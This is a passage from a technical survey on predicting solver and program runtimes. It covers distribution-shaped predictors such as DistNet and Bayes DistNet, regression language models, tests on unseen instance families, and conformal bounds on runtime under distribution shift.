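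Eggensperger and colleagues tested DistNet on seven datasets of 2,000 to 11,747 instances each, running the solver 100 times per instance. To see which shapes fit, they first fitted a curve to each instance's 100 runtimes and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. The table gives the share of instances on which the test rejected a shape at the 1% level. The last three columns give the average loss with a log-normal shape (lower is better). "Fitted" is a curve fitted to the test instance's own runs, while the forest and DistNet predict the curve from features alone, for instances outside their training data.

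| Solver and instances | Log-normal rejected | Inverse normal rejected | Fitted | Forest | DistNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clasp, factoring | 10.2% | 12.0% | −0.35 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Saps, random SAT | 0.1% | 4.0% | −0.88 | −0.29 | −0.52 |
| Spear, quasigroup completion | 1.1% | 52.1% | −1.20 | −0.96 | −1.10 |
| YalSAT, quasigroup completion | 0.0% | 6.8% | −0.78 | −0.74 | −0.75 |
| Spear, graph coloring | 15.2% | 26.7% | −0.93 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
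| YalSAT, graph coloring | 0.0% | 25.3% | −0.94 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
| LPG, route planning | 12.7% | 20.2% | −0.90 | −0.84 | −0.85 |

The log-normal had the lowest rejection rate on all seven datasets. The inverse normal, which also has a long upper tail, came close on some datasets but was rejected for about half the instances in one. The exponential, used in the earlier examples, was rejected for every instance in two datasets.

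DistNet's loss was lower than the forest's in every row. The difference was largest on Spear's graph-coloring problems, where the forest predicted poor parameters for instances with very short runtimes. DistNet's loss was still higher than that of the fitted curves, by a little on some datasets and by a lot on others. On the random SAT formulas the gap was 0.36, which means the fitted curves gave the observed runtimes about 1.4 times the density that DistNet did, on average.

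These tests were easier than real use in two ways. Each dataset came from a single source, with training and test instances drawn from the same pool. Eggensperger and colleagues also kept only instances that the solver finished within the time limit on every run, so the networks never trained on censored runs or on instances hard enough to produce them. They say the method assumes large, homogeneous, uncensored instance sets.

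### What a good fit leaves open

The low rejection rates are weaker evidence of a good fit than they look. A test at the 1% level should reject a correct shape about 1% of the time, yet it rejected the log-normal on 0.0% of YalSAT's 11,747 quasigroup instances. This is probably because each curve was fitted to the same 100 runs used to test it, which makes the gaps between curve and data smaller than those the standard test is designed for.

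The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also misses errors in the tails. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) calls its statistic nearly useless there. With 100 runs, the test rejects at the 1% level only if the predicted and observed curves differ by more than about 16 percentage points somewhere. If a model gives a run a 1% chance of taking over an hour and the true chance is 5%, the gap at one hour is only 4 points.

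The same paper cites evidence that the main kind of modern SAT solver often has Pareto–Lévy runtimes, whose upper tail is much heavier than a log-normal's, and that frequent restarts can remove this heavy tail. A model trained on runs with one restart policy may therefore predict the wrong tail for the same solver with a different policy.

The fast end of the distribution matters when many copies of a solver run in parallel and the job ends as soon as one finishes. If S(t) is the chance that one copy is still running at time t, the chance that M independent copies are all still running is S(t)^M. *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (2026) used 384 copies of the solver CP-SAT to place points on a grid with no three in a line. If each copy has a 1% chance of finishing within a minute, the chance that at least one of 384 independent copies does is 98%. If each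 copy's chance is 0.1%, that figure drops to 32%. An error of 0.9 percentage points in the single-run forecast can therefore shift the parallel forecast by 66 points.

To measure this end of the curve, the study ran the solver 10,436 times on one grid size, with time limits at which at least one of 384 parallel copies would finish about 99% of the time. This implies that only about 1.2% of single runs finish. Censoring the rest doesn't harm the parallel forecast, which needs only the start of the curve.

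### Bayes DistNet: a distribution over the weights

DistNet has one fixed set of weights, which may be a poor guess when data is scarce. Tuero and Buro (2021), in *Bayes DistNet*, replaced each weight with a normal distribution. For each forecast, the model draws 16 sets of weights and predicts one runtime with each. During training, it also fits a log-normal or inverse normal curve to the 16 predictions. Training rewards curves that give the observed runtimes a high likelihood, using the censored likelihood for stopped runs, and penalizes weight distributions that are far from a starting assumption.

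In this design, each set of weights gives a single runtime, so the differences between draws have to represent both the solver's randomness and uncertainty about the weights. A wide forecast could mean that the solver's runtime varies a lot on this instance or that the model has little relevant data, and the width alone doesn't show which.

Tuero and Buro compared the networks on two of the seven datasets. They trained them on between 1 and 16 runs per instance and tested them on all 100 runs of new instances. The table shows their results for Clasp on factoring problems, using the log-normal distribution. For each instance, the largest gap is the greatest difference, at any time, between the predicted probability that a run has finished and the share of the 100 runs that had finished. The table gives the average over instances.

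| Training data | DistNet loss | Bayes DistNet loss | DistNet largest gap | Bayes DistNet largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run per instance | 1.24 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 2 runs | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 4 runs | 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 8 runs | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 runs | −0.16 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 runs, 40% censored | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 8 runs, 60% censored | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
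| 8 runs, 80% censored | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

With one run per instance, the Bayesian version was far better than DistNet, but the advantage had gone by eight runs. It lasted longer with the inverse normal shape, where the Bayesian version's loss on the planning dataset with 16 runs was still −0.67, against −0.45 for DistNet. With one run per instance, DistNet put 40% of the probability beyond 1.5 times the longest runtime seen in 100 runs, so its forecasts were too wide, rather than too narrow and overconfident as people often expect of neural networks.

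The largest gap comes closer to measuring calibration than the loss does. Even with 16 runs per instance and no shift, the predicted chance of finishing by some particular time was off by about 25 percentage points on a typical instance, and random variation in 100 runs would explain only about 9. The forecasts could still be calibrated over the whole dataset, because errors on formulas with the same features can cancel out, but someone solving a single formula would typically still face the 25-point error.

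In the censored rows, both networks were trained with the censored likelihood on runs cut off at a common limit and tested on complete runtimes, so these rows also test prediction under a longer time limit. Bayes DistNet lost less accuracy as censoring increased, but with 80% of runs censored its largest gap was 0.40, and on the planning dataset it was 0.68. Its advantage also depended on the distribution shape. With the inverse normal and 80% censoring on the factoring problems, DistNet had a slightly lower loss, 0.35 against 0.37. The censored likelihood removes a known bias but doesn't recover the missing information about long runs.

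### The feature-shift test

Tuero and Buro also tested the models far from the training data. They left one factoring instance out of training, then shifted all its scaled features by the same amount, from −8 to +8 standard deviations. Bayes DistNet's predicted interquartile range, which should contain the middle half of the runtimes, widened as the features moved further from their original values, while DistNet's stayed narrow.

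The experiment had no true runtimes to compare with the forecasts. Features altered in this way may not belong to any real formula, so there may be nothing for the solver to run. The result shows that Bayes DistNet's confidence is sensitive to this shift, but not what fraction of a new family's runtimes the wider range would contain.

The Bayesian weights may not be the only cause of the difference, because the networks also use different activation functions. DistNet uses tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, so its forecast hardly changes once the feature values are extreme. Bayes DistNet uses softplus, which keeps rising with its input, so small differences between weight draws can grow into large differences in predicted runtime. Comparing the two networks with the same activation function would separate the two causes.

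A real change of instance family is also unlikely to shift every feature by the same amount in the same direction, so moving one instance along a single line gives only weak evidence about such a change.

### Regression language models: numbers written as text

All these models need someone to design features. Newer models instead read the input as text and write their prediction as text. Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, trained one with 300 million parameters to read source code and predict its memory use or, for small programs on a graphics processor, its running time. The model writes each number as a sign, an exponent and then digits, so 72.5 becomes 725 × 10⁻¹.

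The model assigns each symbol a probability given the symbols before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole number. If the sign and exponent are certain, and the digits 7, 2 and 5 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in turn, then 72.5 has a probability of 0.12. The distribution doesn't need a preset shape, such as a log-normal, and it can have two peaks, for instance if a program is either very fast or very slow.

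Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, analyze this as a histogram that gets finer with every digit. Three decimal digits make 1,000 bins, though the model only ever chooses among ten symbols. For numbers between 0 and 1 written with k binary digits and learned from N examples, the expected squared error of the estimated density f is about

(2^(−2k) / 12) · ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k / N

The first term falls with more digits because the bins get narrower, and the second rises because each bin has fewer examples. With 16,384 examples from a bell-shaped distribution, about five binary digits worked best. On 25 standard tabular datasets, none about code, this kind of output had a negative log likelihood below 0.7 on test data, while a mixture of normal distributions reached 7.5 on one dataset.

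In practice, a program estimates an interval by sampling many numbers from the model's probabilities. Akhauri, Song and colleagues take the median of 64 samples as the prediction. One wrong exponent can produce an enormous outlier. If 63 samples are 70 and one is 7 million, the median is 70, but the mean is about 109,000 and the standard deviation is useless as a measure of confidence. Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely symbols even more likely, which narrows the interval without making the model more accurate. Song and Bahri found that a temperature of about 1 matched the true distributions best.

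Akhauri, Song and colleagues plotted some predicted distributions for code but did not check whether their spread matched the prediction errors. Their main measure is rank correlation, which was above 0.9 for the memory use of Python solutions to programming problems and about 0.5 for running times on the graphics processor. Rank correlation measures only whether the model puts programs in the right order, so a model whose predictions are all 100 times too high can still score a perfect 1.

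Their test on new programming languages has the same limitation. The model was trained mostly on C++, with smaller samples of Go, Haskell and Rust. Its rank correlation for memory use averaged 0.58 on those three and 0.40 on eight languages missing from the training set. Spreading the C++ share of the training data over six languages lowered the 0.40 average to 0.37. The training and test sets contain solutions to the same programming problems, so completely new programs would probably be harder to predict.

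*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) did check the spread of an earlier model of this type. The model predicted how efficiently Google's computing clusters would run, a result that otherwise takes a simulation of 1 to 18 hours. The variance of its predicted distribution correlated highly with its squared error. This is evidence of discrimination, since the predictions were more spread out where the errors were larger, but not of coverage, because making every predicted variance 100 times smaller would leave the correlation unchanged and make the intervals far too narrow.

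*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) trains language models to predict numbers in general, using a reward for the whole set of sampled answers. It finds that the standard deviation of these answers then follows the error more closely than after ordinary fine-tuning or a reward based on squared error. It also measures the coverage of 90% intervals, but after a separate step that recalibrates the variances, so the coverage result applies to the corrected intervals and not to the raw spread of the samples.

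## How runtime predictors fare on unseen instance families

Random splits, such as the cross-validation used by Hutter and colleagues, put instances from the same family in both the training and test data, so they can't show how well a runtime model predicts on a new family. One test that held out whole families, in numerical optimization rather than SAT, measured accuracy but not calibration.

### One function held out of 24

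Tanaka and colleagues, who stretched functions to break a model's shortcuts, also tested their models on functions missing from the training data. An optimization algorithm searches for the input that minimizes a function. Given two such algorithms, the models predict the probability that a run of one finds a lower value than a run of the other within the same number of function evaluations, with ties counting half. The models therefore predict how well a computation will perform, but not its runtime.

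The benchmark has 24 functions, each with many variants, so a function is a family and its variants are the instances. In the ordinary test, the models train on 100 variants of every function and predict the results for ten other variants of each. In the hold-out test, they train on 23 functions and predict the results for variants of the 24th, and the test repeats this for every function. The score is

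R² = 1 − Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

where ŷ_i is the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts ȳ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Tanaka and colleagues ran the hold-out test under 36 conditions, which combined three pairs of algorithms, two sets of features, three ways of computing them, and training with or without extra data. The median R² was negative in all 36, ranging from −0.94 to −0.16. Always predicting the average of the 23 training functions, without using the features, would have done better, scoring about −0.09 at worst. Some loss is unavoidable because R² compares predictions with an average that includes the unseen function. Leaving that function out of the average increases its distance from the average by a factor of 24/23, which raises the squared error by at most 9%.

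The study tried two remedies. One computes the features from the ranks of a function's values instead of the values, so stretching can't affect them. The other adds a stretched copy of every training instance and reruns the algorithms on it. The table gives R² for a pair of algorithms that use only the order of the values. The "stretched" column averages over four kinds of stretching not used in the training copies.

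| Features | Stretched copies in training | Familiar functions | Familiar functions, stretched | Held-out functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | No | 0.85 | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| Values | Yes | 0.75 | 0.58 | −0.81 |
| Ranks | No | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.70 |
| Ranks | Yes | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| Both | No | 0.85 | 0.26 | −0.89 |
| Both | Yes | 0.76 | 0.69 | −0.73 |

Both remedies worked against stretching, which keeps the order of the values. They did not work against new functions, which order the values differently, because neither remedy gives the model any information about how algorithms perform on an order absent from its training data. For a third pair of algorithms, which use the values directly, the stretched copies made the hold-out results worse.

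The features had probably served as a proxy for the family. With 100 variants of each function in the training data, a model can score well by identifying the function and predicting the algorithm that usually performs best on it. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2025 warning by Petelin and Cenikj that splitting training and test data by variant measures how well a model identifies functions. On an unseen function, such a model predicts the algorithm that usually performs best on the known function with the most similar features.

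For questions about new functions, the sample size is the 24 functions, not the 2,400 variants, so adding more variants of the same functions doesn't help. On stretched functions, using only the features that stretching cannot affect gives an R² 0.22 higher than using the full set, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.34. That interval treats the 24 functions as fixed. When Tanaka and colleagues resampled the functions too, it widened to between −0.10 and 0.62, so the advantage might not hold for other functions. Any estimate of calibration on new families has the same problem if it uses only a few families.

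### SAT formulas of different sizes

*GraphBench* measured eleven solvers on 107,866 formulas from SAT competitions, a library for tuning solvers, and three generators. It offers three nested sets of formulas. The table gives the root mean squared error of models that use handcrafted features to predict the log10 runtime of Kissat, the winner of the 2024 SAT Competition.

| Set | Largest formulas allowed | Random forest | Boosted trees |
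|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3,000 variables, 15,000 clauses | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 20,000 variables, 80,000 clauses | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Large | No limit | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The error hardly changes with the size limit, but this isn't evidence that a model trained on small formulas would work on large ones. The benchmark describes no test on an unseen size range or source. Half of all the formulas have 1,879 variables or fewer, so small formulas also make up much of the large set. The time limit also affects the errors. The target counts a timeout as ten times the limit, so its value is a full unit higher for a formula that just times out than for one that just finishes.

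Graph neural networks take the formula itself as input, represented as a graph of variables and clauses, instead of a list of features. On the small set, the best network had an error of 0.51 for Kissat, or a factor of 3.2, against 0.64, or a factor of 4.4, for the best model with hand-made features. The best networks also had lower errors for the other three solvers, by 0.05 to 0.13. However, each network result is the best of 14 combinations of network and graph, and the combination with an error of 0.51 for Kissat had an error of 0.86 for KissatMABDC. The networks ran out of memory on the medium and large sets. Their advantage is therefore shown only for point error on small formulas, and *GraphBench* does not test whether it carries over to an unfamiliar generator.

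### New settings and new machines

Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, predicted the runtimes of neural networks from a description of the job. In the most controlled part, they timed 64 configurations of two small language models, varying the batch size, input length, output limit and decoding method. They trained regression models on 32 of these configurations and tested them on 16 others. The test configurations recombine settings seen in training, with no new model or hardware, so the shift is mild.

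The study also tested three large language models as runtime predictors, with either no examples or five. In the table, a positive average signed error means the predictions were too high on average.

| Predictor | Measured examples | Average error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 32 | 4.6% | +3.1% |
| Random forest | 32 | 5.0% | +1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 8.2% | −4.6% |
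| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 19.0% | +8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 55.8% | +20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 98.6% | −98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 57.2% | +33.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 89.9% | −89.9% |
| Median of the training runtimes | 32 | 64.3% | +25.3% |

The tree models' point errors came close to the limit set by measurement noise, since runtimes of the same configuration typically varied by about 3% between program launches. Molakalapalli and colleagues also report "coverage", by which they mean the share of jobs for which a predictor gave a valid answer.

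Without examples, the accuracy of the language model Claude depended heavily on the kind of job. Its average error was 27% on one type of training run, the lowest of any method there. On networks that encode one text and then generate another, its average error was 67%, and every prediction was too low. Giving it five examples cut the error on these networks to 22%, but raised the error on the first type of run to 39%. A few measurements from a new kind of job can therefore correct a large bias, but they can also make predictions less accurate.

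A change of machine can similarly make predictions worse. *TLP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied models that help a compiler choose the fastest of many equivalent programs, and reported that a model trained on one type of hardware usually performs poorly on another. To address this, it used a network that shares most of its weights across machines but has separate outputs for each. The network needs only 7% of the usual data from the new machine, but that is still about 600,000 measured programs. Collecting a full set on one processor took more than 50 days, so collecting 7% would take about three and a half days. The resulting model made the compiler's search 4.7 times faster on ordinary processors than an earlier model did, though this speedup measures usefulness rather than calibration. According to Molakalapalli and colleagues, the 2025 system NeuSight predicts runtimes on unseen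 graphics processors without running the job there, by modeling small pieces of the computation.

Researchers have done less work on unseen types of program. The regression language models of Akhauri, Song and colleagues were less accurate at ranking programs written in languages missing from their training data, but that test did not measure calibration or the size of the errors.

### When a shift does less harm

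Dietrich and Doerr (2024), in *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models*, made 11,800 functions by mixing the same 24 benchmark functions in random proportions. Their models chose among seven algorithms. Each model's score was how much it closed the performance gap between the best single algorithm and a perfect choice for each function. This score measures neither runtime error nor calibration.

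Models trained on 120 variants of the original functions never beat the best single algorithm, although nearly all the mixtures lay between the originals in a two-dimensional projection of the features. Models can therefore do poorly on a new family even when familiar ones surround it. Models trained on a random sample of the mixtures did best on the remaining mixtures. Contrary to what Dietrich and Doerr had expected, samples chosen for diversity did better only on test sets chosen the same way and on the original functions, which the diverse samples tended to include more often. Performance depended most on how well the training distribution matched the test distribution.

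More data partly made up for a mismatch. A random sample of 24 functions closed 4% of the gap on unseen mixtures, whereas a diverse sample needed at least 120 functions to close any of it. At larger sizes, a diverse sample did about as well as a random sample one size smaller.

*Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on the error of models that use features of the solver, such as measurements of its code, as well as features of the instance. Part of the bound grows as the 3/4 power of the chi-square distance between the training and test distributions, so doubling the distance multiplies that part by about 1.7. One term falls with the square root of the training set size when the distributions match, but only with the fourth root when they differ, so halving it takes four times the data in the first case and sixteen times in the second.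 The bound also increases with the size of the network's weights, so Wu and colleagues advise against large models when the shift is strong.

For training probabilities p and test probabilities q, the chi-square distance usually has the form

Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i

If the new family contains a kind of instance that never occurs in training, its training probability p is zero, so the distance is infinite and a bound of this form places no limit on the error. The bound is more useful when the proportions of familiar kinds change.

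### Hardness that the features miss

Two formulas can have similar features but very different runtimes. *HardCore Generation* (2024) traces the hardness of an unsatisfiable formula to its core, a minimal set of clauses that contradict each other. A solver that finds a contradiction in the core has proved the whole formula unsatisfiable. Early neural generators produced artificial formulas that were structurally similar to real ones but much easier to solve, which *HardCore Generation* calls hardness collapse.

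Adding a single clause to a formula can sharply reduce a solver's runtime. Suppose a hard formula has 10,000 clauses, including "A or B", "not A or B" and "A or not B". Adding "not A or not B" makes the formula unsatisfiable, because these four clauses contradict each other. The number of clauses rises by only 0.01% and the usual averages barely change, but a solver may now finish almost at once. A model that uses only these counts and averages would give both formulas nearly the same runtime forecast and interval. Features from a short trial run of a solver might reveal the difference.

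The paper's own generator keeps the original core and repeatedly breaks up easier ones. Adding its formulas to the training data cut the average error of runtime predictions by 20 to 50% on one set of circuit-checking formulas, while adding formulas from other generators made no significant difference. This gain in accuracy was within one family, but it suggests that training formulas for a new family should match its hardness as well as its structure.

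### Sizes beyond the training range

Like a random forest, a boosted-tree model can't follow a trend beyond its training data, because it adds up fixed values from its leaves. The largest formula in *GraphBench* has about 25.9 million variables. A tree model trained on the small set would treat that count as if it were 3,000.

A linear model can extrapolate, but not always well. Suppose a job's runtime is proportional to the length of its input, and the training data includes lengths of 128 and 512. At a length of 2,048, the true runtime is 16 times the runtime at 128. A tree predicts the runtime for 512, which is too low by a factor of 4. A linear model of log runtime with raw length as its input multiplies the runtime by 4 for every 384 units of length. It predicts 4⁵, or 1,024, times the runtime at 128, which is too high by a factor of 64. The same model would be exactly right if its input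 were the logarithm of the length.

Another approach starts with a formula for how runtime scales and learns a correction. Molakalapalli and colleagues estimated the time of one pass through a network from its number of operations, its memory traffic and the hardware's peak speeds. The estimates were 56% too low on average. Boosted trees trained to correct them had an average error of 2.75 milliseconds, compared with 11.9 milliseconds for boosted trees that predicted the runtime directly from the same inputs. The 42 test jobs resembled the training jobs, so this comparison doesn't test extrapolation, but the formula's estimate does keep growing with the size of the job.

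### What point errors imply for coverage

Tanaka and colleagues, *GraphBench* and Molakalapalli and colleagues all score single predictions, not intervals. Their results can't show directly how often an interval would have contained the true value, but a point error implies a coverage once the shape of the errors is known. If a model claims a standard deviation s, and its errors on a new family are normal with mean zero and standard deviation e, its 90% intervals cover a share of

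2Φ(1.645 · s/e) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a model claims 0.47 in log10 runtime, which was the forest's cross-validation error for Minisat in the study by Hutter and colleagues, and its true error on a new family is 1.0. The 90% intervals then cover about 56%. For a forecast of 100 seconds, the stated interval runs from 17 to 590 seconds, but one that really covered 90% would have to run from 2.3 to 4,400.

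For the pair of algorithms in the first table, R² fell from 0.85 to −0.86, which means the typical error grew by a factor of 3.5. If a model's intervals had the right width for familiar functions and kept that width on unseen ones, the same formula gives a coverage of about 36%. This figure is rough because the target there is a probability between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be exactly normal.

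The calculation assumes the model's stated uncertainty stays the same. A model that widened its intervals on a new family would do better. Bayes DistNet's forecasts did widen when its input features shifted, but that experiment had no true runtimes to check them against.

The shape of the error distribution matters as much as the size of the errors. In every row below, the model's predicted error is 0.47 and its root mean squared error on the new family is 1.0.

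| Errors on the new family | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Every formula takes ten times as long as predicted | 0% |
| All formulas take about 7.6 times as long as predicted, with the old spread of 0.47 around that | 41% |
| Normal errors with mean zero | 56% |
| 90% of formulas have the old error, and 10% have errors with a spread of 2.8 | 83% |

The case in the second row is particularly risky for anyone who sets a time limit at the top of the interval, because about 59% of runs would exceed that limit. The model implies 5%, and normal errors centered on zero would give 22%.

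## Conformal bounds on runtime and cost

The intervals described so far depend on a model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so they fail when that estimate is wrong. Conformal prediction instead measures the model's errors on runs outside its training data and uses them to set the width of the bound. It guarantees coverage for any model, as long as the new runs resemble the measured ones. A new instance family breaks that condition, and each method for handling this replaces it with another assumption.

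### From held-out errors to a bound

Split conformal prediction can be used to find a bound that 90% of a solver's runtimes will stay under. The user first fits a runtime model on part of the data, then runs the solver on, say, 99 other formulas, called the calibration set. Each run's score is its true base-10 log runtime minus the predicted one, so runs that took longer than predicted have higher scores. The 90th smallest score is the margin added to the predicted log runtime of a new formula. If the margin is 0.5 and the model predicts 100 seconds, the bound is 10^2.5, or about 316 seconds.

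For K calibration runs and an allowed miss rate α, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the rank of the score to use as

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With K = 99 and α = 0.1, p is 90. The guarantee is

P(new runtime ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. When the new run's score is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, exchangeability makes it equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90%. If ties are impossible, coverage also can't exceed 1 − α + 1/(K + 1), which is 91% here.

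This argument does not require the model to be accurate. An inaccurate model has large errors and therefore a large margin, so the bound is valid but loose.

The formula also requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration runs, as Liu, Giridhara and Sabek (2025) show in *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization*. This is 9 runs for a 90% bound, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With eight runs and a 90% target, p is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the only valid bound is infinite.

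Timeouts make the requirement harder to meet. Giving an unfinished calibration run an infinite score is safe because it can only raise the bound. With 99 runs and a 90% target, the bound is finite only if at most nine runs timed out. In the competition mixture that Hutter and colleagues used, at least half of Minisat's runs hit the limit, so a 90% bound computed this way would be infinite. The censored likelihood can give a finite bound, but only by assuming the shape of the distribution for the unobserved runtimes.

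### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over new runs and possible calibration sets. For a particular calibration set of 99 runs, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

Differences between families can be much larger. Like the earlier classifier that output 0.7 for every formula, a bound can have the right coverage on a mixture of families but not on any one of them. If it covers 97.5% of random 3-SAT formulas and 60% of circuit formulas, it covers 90% of a mixture with 80% random formulas. If only circuit formulas then arrive, coverage falls to 60%. Coverage is therefore not guaranteed within each family, or after the mixture changes.

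No method can fully remove the first limitation. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) cites proofs that when features vary continuously, no interval of finite width can guarantee coverage at every feature value for every distribution. However, calibrating each group separately can achieve coverage within a few chosen groups.

### Pitot: programs that share a device

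In *Interference-Aware Edge Runtime Prediction with Conformal Matrix Completion*, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use separate calibration in Pitot, a system that bounds the runtimes of programs on small computers near their users. These computers often run several programs at once, which slows each program by up to 20 times in the measured data.

Pitot predicts log runtime as the sum of four terms. The first two represent the program's difficulty and the speed of the platform, meaning a device together with the software that executes the program. A neural network computes the other two, which adjust for how well the program suits the platform and for the slowdown from other programs.

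Pitot trains its network to predict a high quantile of the runtime directly. For the 90% quantile, the training loss weights each unit of underprediction by 0.9 and each unit of overprediction by 0.1, which pushes the prediction toward the value that 90% of runs stay under. The predicted quantile is higher for erratic programs, whereas adding one margin to every prediction would widen the bound by the same factor for steady and erratic programs. A conformal margin then corrects the remaining error. The tightest bounds can come from training on a quantile other than the final target. In one example with a 95% target, they came from networks trained on quantiles between 80% and 90%.

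Huang and colleagues collected 410,970 measurements of 249 benchmark programs on 24 devices, from a microcontroller to desktop computers. In 53,637 of them the program ran alone, and in the rest it ran alongside one to three others. When trained to predict average runtimes, Pitot had an error as low as 5.2%. Huang and colleagues measured the tightness of the bounds by their average excess over the true runtime, so a bound of 15 seconds on a 10-second run counts as 50%. Pitot's bounds were on average 44% tighter than those of the next best method, and up to 58% tighter. They do not report how often the bounds held.

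Runtimes are less predictable when more programs run at once, so Pitot has a separate calibration set for each number of programs. If a bound covers 90% of runs with one program and 90% of runs with four, it covers 90% of any mixture of the two. Coverage should therefore hold when devices become more or less busy. Huang and colleagues argue this from exchangeability within each set but do not test it. The argument requires the programs and devices within each set to stay the same, so if busy devices start to run different programs, the old calibration scores for four programs no longer apply.

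Pitot requires at least one earlier measurement of every program and every platform, so it doesn't cover new programs. Huang and colleagues call prediction for arbitrary unknown programs impossible in general.

### Database queries and optimization solvers

Liu and colleagues apply the same method to databases, where a learned optimizer chooses a plan, or sequence of operations, for answering a query. They use the conformal margin to turn the plan's predicted cost into a range for its actual running time. They can calibrate separately for each pattern of operations if each has enough scores, at least nine for a 90% bound. When their plan search reaches a pattern absent from the calibration data, it uses the largest margin of any known pattern. This makes the search cautious about unfamiliar plans but doesn't guarantee coverage, because the errors on a new pattern could be larger than on all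 the known ones.

Conformal prediction can also bound how far a solution is from the best one when a solver stops early. Mixed-integer programs are optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solvers often find the best solution long before they prove it is the best. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) train a network to estimate how far the current solution is from the best one, and stop the solver when the estimate falls below a threshold. They set the threshold on solved instances so that the solution is within 0.1% of the best with 95% probability. Compared with the commercial solver Gurobi, this cut solving time by 66 to 95% on five families of problems and by 8% on a sixth.

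Most families had 100 calibration instances, and the threshold had to work for 96 of them. One family of power-grid problems had only 28, so its threshold had to work for all 28, and the hardest one determined when the solver could stop. Each family had its own network and threshold, and the guarantee applies only to new instances from that family.

### Reweighting the calibration runs

If the mixture of formulas changes in a known way, the calibration runs can be reweighted to match it. Lee and colleagues credit Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) with extending conformal prediction to this kind of shift, in which the features change but the distribution of runtimes given the features does not. Each calibration run gets a weight

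w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of its features in the calibration population and q(x) the density in the new one. The new formula gets a weight too, and because its score is unknown, the method places that weight at infinity. The margin is the point below which 90% of the total weight lies.

Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration formulas are random 3-SAT and nine are circuit formulas, the features separate the two, and all new formulas are circuit formulas. Each random formula gets a weight of 0, and each circuit formula gets 1/(9/99) = 11. The new formula's weight is also 11 and is placed at infinity, so a tenth of the total weight of 110 is at infinity. The 90% bound is still finite, but it depends on the largest of the nine circuit scores, and the 90 random formulas have no effect on it. With only eight circuit formulas in the calibration set, a ninth of the weight would be at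 infinity and the bound would be infinite.

If the calibration set contains no circuit formulas, p(x) is zero for every new formula. The ratio then has no finite value, the known scores get no weight, and the bound is infinite.

A user can at least see that an infinite bound is uninformative. The failure is worse when the new family has familiar features but different runtimes, as with the two nearly identical formulas in the earlier example, where an extra clause made one of them easy. The weights are then all close to 1 and the bound is finite, but the assumption that runtimes depend on the features in the same way in both families is false. In practice, people must also estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) from samples, which adds further error.

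### Bounding the loss of coverage

Another approach leaves the bound alone and limits how much coverage a shift can cost. Lee and colleagues cite work by Barber and colleagues (2022) that allows for unknown departures from exchangeability. Clarke and Stellato prove a simple result of this type, in which coverage after the shift is at least

1 − α − ρ

Here ρ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between them. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

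The result's lower bound on coverage can be close to the true coverage. In the example from the previous section, a model's 90% intervals were based on normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.47, but the errors on the new family had a standard deviation of 1.0. The distance between the two error distributions is 0.35, so the result guarantees coverage of at least 55%. The true coverage was 56%.

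If a family shares no formulas with the calibration data, the distance between the two sets of formulas is 1, and the result guarantees nothing. The distance between the two sets of scores may be much smaller, because a model can make errors of similar size on very different formulas. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the distance between scores and raise the margin accordingly. With 99 calibration runs and a 90% target, a distance of 0.05 moves the margin from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. A distance of 0.09 moves it to the largest score, and for larger distances no observed score is high enough.

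They report that the adjusted bounds kept their stated confidence when the query workload changed. But estimating the distance between scores requires scores from the new workload, so someone has to run some of its queries first.

### Adjusting the bounds as results arrive

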